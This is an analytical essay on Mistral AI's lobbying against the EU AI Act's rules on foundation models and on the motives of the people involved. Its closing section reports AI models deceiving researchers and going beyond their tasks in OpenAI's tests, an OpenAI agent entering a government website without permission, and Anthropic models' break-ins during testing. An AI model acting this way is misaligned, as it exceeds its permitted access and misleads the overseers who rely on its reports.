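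It is harder to tell whether Mistral Large 3 passed the 10^25 threshold. It has 675 billion parameters but uses only 41 billion of them for any one token, according to Artificial Analysis' *Mistral Large 3*, and only the parameters in use count in the formula. It would therefore need about 41 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, which is a very large amount of text. Mistral trained the model on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral 3*. If each chip managed 400 trillion useful operations a second, a reasonable assumption for that hardware, they would reach the threshold in a little over three months. Large 4 is also uncertain if it too uses only part of its trillion parameters at a time, though because it is bigger, Mistral probably used more compute to train it than Large 3.

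### Cédric O's account under oath

O gave his account to the French parliamentary inquiry on 13 May 2026, the day after Mensch testified. The Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Cédric O* (2026) records him saying that the original AI Act was balanced, but that after Elon Musk's letter on the risks of AI, the Commission "woke up" and decided it urgently had to regulate large models. He said the provisions he objected to, and had spoken about publicly, dated from September 2023.

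That date is wrong for the dispute as a whole. Parliament adopted its duties for foundation models in June, and O helped start a letter against them the same month. He may have been thinking of the compute threshold, since Parliament's text had none and negotiators were discussing separate tiers that autumn. The date would then be roughly right for the part of the law he criticised most at the hearing, but his public objections started earlier and were broader. He also describes the Commission as taking the lead, although Parliament voted for the duties on every foundation model.

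He also told the deputies that above a certain level of training compute, "vous devez solliciter une autorisation" ("you must apply for authorisation"). The Act doesn't require a company to get permission to train or release a model. *Article 52* requires it to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the Act's condition for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. The company can argue at the same time that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply.

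There is some reason to confuse notification with authorisation. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains that the notification can fall due before training ends, because companies plan their computing in advance. A start-up that has to write to Brussels before finishing its model may well feel that it is asking permission. But the legal difference is large, because an official who has to authorise something can block it by doing nothing.

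O's main complaint was that the law regulates power regardless of purpose, so it doesn't matter whether Météo-France, the French weather service, uses a model to study clouds or someone else uses it to build products for children. This is also partly wrong, because the Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, which a model trained only on clouds would not do. He would be right about a general-purpose model that Météo-France used for weather.

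He was more persuasive when he proposed an alternative. He had negotiated the EU's law on large online platforms, which puts heavier duties on services with very many users, and he said he would accept strong duties on AI companies that worked in risky fields or had a similar number of users. He also thought that powerful models would become easier to train, so a fixed compute threshold would burden smaller and smaller firms. The Commission can raise the threshold, but it would have to use that power to avoid this problem. Rules based on user numbers would be hard to apply to open-weight models, because nobody can reliably count the users of a model running on other people's machines. They could also miss the misuse that worries critics of these models, since one user is enough to cause it.

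O, who had once feared for Mistral, now said that the rules on powerful models were no problem for a firm that had raised so much money, but that small new firms would suffer. When the rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, remarked that the Act had not stopped Mistral from doing very well, he replied that Mistral had existed before the Act, and that the better question was whether anyone could have founded it afterwards. It's a fair question, although a start-up doesn't face the most expensive duties until it can spend tens of millions of euros on a single model.

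### What Mistral won, and how much of it was Mistral's doing

Mensch wanted the law not to regulate models, but the final Act does. Models below the threshold were spared most of the duties Parliament had proposed, including those to reduce risks, run a quality management system and register the model, and open models below it were spared more. Mensch told Le Monde that the final Act was "perfectly manageable for us", as quoted by Corporate Europe Observatory. Mistral did not get an exemption for open models above the threshold, the concession that mattered most to its ambitions.

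Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that lobbying by Mistral and Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, "tipped the scales". There is decent evidence that Mistral had some influence on the French position. It had access to the French government, its lobbyist was a former minister close to Macron, and France and Germany named companies like Mistral when they argued against the rules.

But many others lobbied for similar rules. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, and its founder, Jonas Andrulis, was a guest at the cabinet's summer retreat. In lobbying papers obtained by the German group LobbyControl, the company insisted that the law should cover applications but not models. Google, OpenAI and Microsoft sent their chief executives to Europe to lobby. In October, Bitkom and Numeum (2023), the German and French digital industry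 associations, jointly asked negotiators to keep to the "risk-based approach". CCIA Europe, a lobby group for technology companies, led 15 associations in asking for rules on high-risk applications and none on "the underlying technology as such".

The governments also had their own aims. In April 2023, the month Mistral was founded, an internal memo in Germany's economy ministry recommended making the ministry "visible" in AI. Fortune (2023) noted that the German government enthusiastically championed Aleph Alpha, whose backers included SAP and Bosch. According to The Decoder, Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, said that a place in "the top AI league worldwide" depended on regulating the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Italy also signed the joint paper, although neither start-up was Italian.

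Mistral probably strengthened a position that France was already inclined to take, and gave ministers a national success story to defend. It is much less likely to have determined the outcome. The final Act has two tiers, which the three governments had explicitly opposed, and it resembles the graduated compromise already under discussion before their paper. Any negotiation with the member states would probably have narrowed Parliament's list somewhat. Pressure from Paris and Berlin may have made the lower tier lighter, but nobody outside the negotiations can say by how much.

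All of this happened before the interviews that made Mensch's views on AGI well known. Four months after the December deal, he told the New York Times that AGI was about creating God. The open letter, his November statement and the joint paper argue from competitiveness, the cost of compliance and the idea that risk lies in how models are used, and none of them mentions AGI or human extinction. Mensch may well have thought AGI a religious notion all along, but Mistral's case against rules on models did not depend on that view.

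## Did commercial interest shape the position?

Commercial interest very probably shaped Mensch's position, at least in part. Mistral trains and sells models, so a law that does not regulate models saves it money and trouble. That doesn't make Mensch insincere, since people often believe what is in their financial interest, and it has no bearing on whether he is right. It is more useful to ask whether the people behind Mistral changed their views when their interests changed, and whether they later acted as if they had believed their own warnings.

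### From minister to shareholder

Critics point first to Cédric O, who advised Macron and the prime minister on the digital economy from 2017 and was the minister in charge of it from March 2019 to May 2022. Eleven months after leaving office, he became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral through his consulting firm, Nopeunteo. He advised the company on public affairs until February 2024, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026).

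In 2022, while still a minister, O told a tech conference in New York, "As far as I'm concerned, we need more regulation," even if that meant different frameworks in Europe and the United States. Corporate Europe Observatory contrasts this with the open letter he helped start a year later, which warned that the AI Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness.

The group also reports that France's transparency authority, the HATVP, barred O from lobbying his former colleagues in government and from owning shares in tech companies. The actual restriction on shares seems to have been narrower, because O's stake in Mistral would have violated a ban that broad, and the group mentions criticism from French senators but no sanction.

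As for the ban on lobbying, the group doesn't identify an occasion when O approached a former colleague on Mistral's behalf. He may not have needed to, because the government had appointed him to advise it and he could make his case that way. He and Mensch both sat on an advisory committee on generative AI set up by the prime minister, Élisabeth Borne, alongside representatives of Meta, Google, Renault and Dassault Systèmes.

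Corporate Europe Observatory says that O's Mistral shares "reportedly earned him 23 million euros". This was almost certainly a paper value, which O would have earned only by selling. Mistral was a private company less than a year old, and investors had valued it at roughly 2 billion euros in December 2023, so a stake of a little over 1% would have been worth about that much. But an unsold stake may give its owner more reason to care about the law than a sold one, because its value depends on the company's future, and O was saying in public that the law could kill the company.

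When the deputies asked him in May 2026 to declare his interests, O said that he had co-founded Mistral and now ran another AI company, which sells educational products to parents. He did not say whether he still owned Mistral shares.

The French state also had a financial interest. Its public investment bank took part in Mistral's first two funding rounds and kept the amounts confidential, according to Electron Libre. The bank announced the first investment in June 2023. When France asked that November for the rules on foundation models to be withdrawn, the state already had money in a company that stood to benefit. It still held an indirect stake in November 2026, when Mensch denied that Mistral was Macron's "personal project" and said that support for AI crossed political lines, according to eNCA's *Mistral AI not French president's 'personal project'* (2026).

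This makes O look less important, because the ministers he is supposed to have turned around already had public money in the company.

At O's hearing, the rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, suggested that his position had shifted between his time in government and his time at Mistral. O replied that it had not changed "d'un iota" ("one iota") and offered to send her quotations to prove it. He said she was confusing the AI Act with the EU's laws on online platforms and digital markets, which he had negotiated as a minister. The provisions he objected to in the AI Act came after he had left office.

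Mensch has a fair case that commercial interest didn't shape which rules he supports. His New York remark predates ChatGPT and doesn't mention rules for models. In 2026 he still wanted tougher rules for some high-risk uses of AI, including products for children, and he regretted that the EU was postponing such rules, even though they were bad for his business. His support for them is probably sincere, because people rarely make up views that lose them money.

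But "not one iota" is hard to believe about competitiveness. In 2022 O thought the drawbacks of diverging from the United States were acceptable, and in 2023 he was warning that they were too great for Europe. The release of ChatGPT in between may have changed his mind. He had also acquired shares in Mistral, and we can't tell from anything he has said how much each of these mattered.

### The Microsoft partnership

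In February 2024, a few weeks before the European Parliament's final vote on the AI Act, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which would invest 15 million euros and offer Mistral's models on its cloud service, Azure. Mistral had just spent months presenting itself to European governments as an alternative to American technology. Green members of the Parliament asked commissioners Thierry Breton and Margrethe Vestager to examine whether Microsoft had used Mistral as a front for its own lobbying, in breach of the rules on transparency and conflicts of interest.

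Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, later said the talks with Mistral had taken "some months of work". Mistral was therefore negotiating with Microsoft while lobbying to soften the EU AI Act, according to Bertuzzi's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* (2024).

Smith's phrase leaves the exact number of months unclear, and the number matters. The companies announced the deal in late February. If the talks lasted two months, they started around Christmas, after negotiators in Brussels had settled the main points of the Act. If they lasted three, they started in late November, when the fight over foundation models was at its worst. Mensch made his public statement in mid-November, so the talks would have had to last more than three months to have been under way by then.

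Some overlap is therefore likely, so ministers may have been defending Mistral as a European rival to the American giants without knowing that it was looking for an American partner, which they would have had good reason to want to know.

The overlap is much weaker evidence that Microsoft was behind the lobbying. O had helped start the open letter in June 2023, and Mensch was already telling people in October that safety was the application maker's job. Mistral also had its own reasons to oppose the rules. O told the deputies that the company had already raised several hundred million euros, so Microsoft's investment was small by comparison, although access to Azure's customers was probably worth more to Mistral than the cash.

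Corporate Europe Observatory cites another observation by Bertuzzi, that the big American companies lobbied less towards the end of the negotiations because Mistral was doing the "dirty work" for them. A secret arrangement would explain this, but so would opportunism, since the companies had less need to lobby if a popular French start-up was already making their argument to the French president. Corporate Europe Observatory offers no document or witness to show that Microsoft asked Mistral for anything.

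The European Commission said it would look into whether the partnership broke competition rules. Britain's competition authority also considered it, and decided in May 2024 that Microsoft had not gained enough influence over Mistral to justify a merger investigation. That decision counts a little against the idea that Mistral was a front for Microsoft, but competition inquiries examine control and market power, not whether one company asked the other to lobby.

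The deal also drew complaints from critics that Mistral had abandoned its open-source ethos by releasing several closed models through Azure (Fortune, 2025). Mensch insisted that the company was still fully committed to open source. But an exemption for open models in the AI Act would not have covered the closed ones Mistral was starting to sell. Its business needed light rules for every kind of model, which Mensch had been asking for.

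### What Mistral did after the law passed

Mensch's tone changed quickly once the Act was settled. Early in 2024 he called the Act manageable, and by May he was calling it very workable. His remaining complaint was about disclosing training data, because he didn't want to be forced to reveal business secrets. Mistral could not avoid the disclosure requirement by releasing its weights.

Critics can fairly ask how a law that might have killed Mistral became manageable within months. One explanation is that the law Mensch accepted was lighter than the one he had fought, and Mistral, having won concessions, had good reason to sound content.

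Mistral's fear of excessive paperwork was more reasonable in 2023 than it looks now, because the company was much smaller. It had just 22 employees during the negotiations, so a compliance team of five would have been almost a quarter of its staff. In May 2026, its actual team of five made up only 0.5%. However, Mistral was growing so fast in 2023 that the burden would soon have become bearable.

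Mistral's voluntary promises are harder to reconcile with what Mensch was saying. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Mistral was one of 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories promised to define levels of severe risk that they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those levels. That month, Mensch told TIME that he could not foresee a capability that would make him hold a model back. He may have signed because he thought no model would come near those levels, but in that case he would not have expected the promise to restrict Mistral. The companies were supposed to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025, and Mistral seems to have missed the deadline.

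In March 2025 Mensch said that regulation wasn't Europe's biggest problem, and named fragmented markets and the ambition of European companies to adopt AI as major challenges (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU's AI regulation is far from ideal but is 'workable'*). Yet in early July he joined more than 40 other European executives in asking the Commission to suspend the Act's main obligations for two years. A week later, Mistral said it would sign the code of practice for general-purpose models. It signed the whole code, including the safety chapter, which requires companies with the most capable models to test them for systemic risks and write a safety framework.

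Mistral asked for a delay and signed the code within about a week of each other. The company seems to have wanted both fewer duties and good relations with the regulator. Signing doesn't prove that Mensch had come to support rules on models, because the code is the easiest way to meet obligations that the law imposes anyway. It does show that he could accept the tests, even though he had once said that nothing in the models' behaviour justified them.

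Mistral also supports some kinds of regulation. Mensch told the deputies in May 2026 that regulating to protect European companies doesn't work. But at the same hearing, his director of public affairs, Audrey Herblin-Stoop, supported giving European companies preference in public contracts and wanted a definition of "sovereign cloud" that would exclude companies under foreign control, according to the Assemblée nationale's record. Mensch wanted the authorities to reserve electricity capacity, and he had said that European companies should be the ones using it for AI.

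There are respectable arguments for all of these proposals, since a government may not want a foreign supplier to be able to switch off its services. But they would also move business from American companies to Mistral, which gets about a fifth of its software revenue from public buyers. Mensch holds that regulation should not pick winners, but he does not seem to apply that principle to rules that would favor Mistral.

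### Do the American labs use fear to protect themselves?

Mensch accuses his rivals of the same thing. In June 2026 he said that OpenAI and Anthropic were using the "marketing of fear" to "solidify monopolies", according to franceinfo. This is the regulatory-capture argument, the idea that an industry's leading companies can turn regulation to their own advantage. A month earlier, besides making his usual point about the cost of compliance, he had told the deputies that companies lobby over how officials will apply each new rule, and that American companies win because they have many more lobbyists in Brussels.

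Rules on AI models can protect incumbents, but the European negotiations of 2023 do not fit that pattern well. Google, OpenAI and Microsoft lobbied hard to weaken Parliament's proposals, which they should have welcomed if the rules would have protected them. Corporate Europe Observatory calculated that 78% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI that year were with corporate interests.

Mensch could reply that big companies fight the rules they dislike and support those they know they can meet. That is plausible, but to prove the charge he would have to identify the rules that OpenAI and Anthropic now support and show that those rules would keep smaller companies out. For example, a rule that applied only above a very high level of training compute would exempt most newcomers, though it would cover Mistral.

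His suspicion became more common in September 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay urging the industry to slow down, and OpenAI and almost the whole American AI sector soon called for the same thing. Baba Aissa (2026), in *« Dario a raison »*, asked why they all agreed and why now. Constantin reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the American president's council of science and technology advisers, told the companies to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic".

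Mensch is surely right that commercial interest plays a part in calls for a slowdown, but a slowdown could be wise even if every company proposing it hoped to profit. Motives matter most when a claim depends on the speaker's word. When Mensch says, without producing test results, that Mistral's models can find every vulnerability credited to Claude Mythos, it matters that he has models to sell. Anthropic's interests matter for the same reason when it vouches for its own safeguards. But anyone can examine the argument that a language model is like the C language without trusting Mensch. The capture theory also does little to explain the position of people such as Yoshua Bengio, who argues for controls on models and has no commercial model to protect.

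One test of whether a company means its warnings is whether it gives anything up for them. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help, but cancelled the launch in late September. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that in internal tests the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. Ha (2026) reports in *OpenAI scraps launch of latest model over security concerns* that the company told CTV News "it didn't quite meet the bar".

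This is evidence against the view that safety talk is only marketing. OpenAI gave up a product that it had built and was about to sell, and saying that the product "didn't quite meet the bar" was not a boast about its power. The sacrifice was limited, though, because OpenAI still had other new models to sell. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two others the week before. It may also have feared lawsuits or embarrassment if customers discovered the deception for themselves, but selfish reasons for withdrawing the product would not make it any less dangerous.

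By the time of his CNBC interview, the day after the cancellation, Mensch was calling the American safety debate "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors". He had some evidence of negligence. An OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website without permission earlier in the month, and Anthropic had already reported its models' break-ins during testing. His claim that the debate was a cover is harder to defend, since Anthropic described its incidents publicly and OpenAI explained why it had cancelled the model. An Anthropic researcher who resigned that month was plainly not covering for his employer either, since he accused AI labs of something very like negligence when he said they were "gambling with our lives".

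Mensch's June and September accusations are also in tension. He first said that his rivals were exaggerating the danger, then that they were being careless with it. Both can be true if the distant dangers are invented and the everyday ones are real, which is probably what he believes. But negligence by the companies that train models is one of the best reasons for regulating those companies. If OpenAI and Anthropic really are careless, their customers can't be expected to make up for it by monitoring their agents.

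Mensch told CNBC that the American lead was "not extremely large" and that Mistral was raising capital to train bigger models. It had no plans to slow down. He therefore has more commercial interest in opposing a binding limit on the most capable models, which could stop Mistral from catching up, than in opposing a voluntary pause by the Americans, which would help it catch up.
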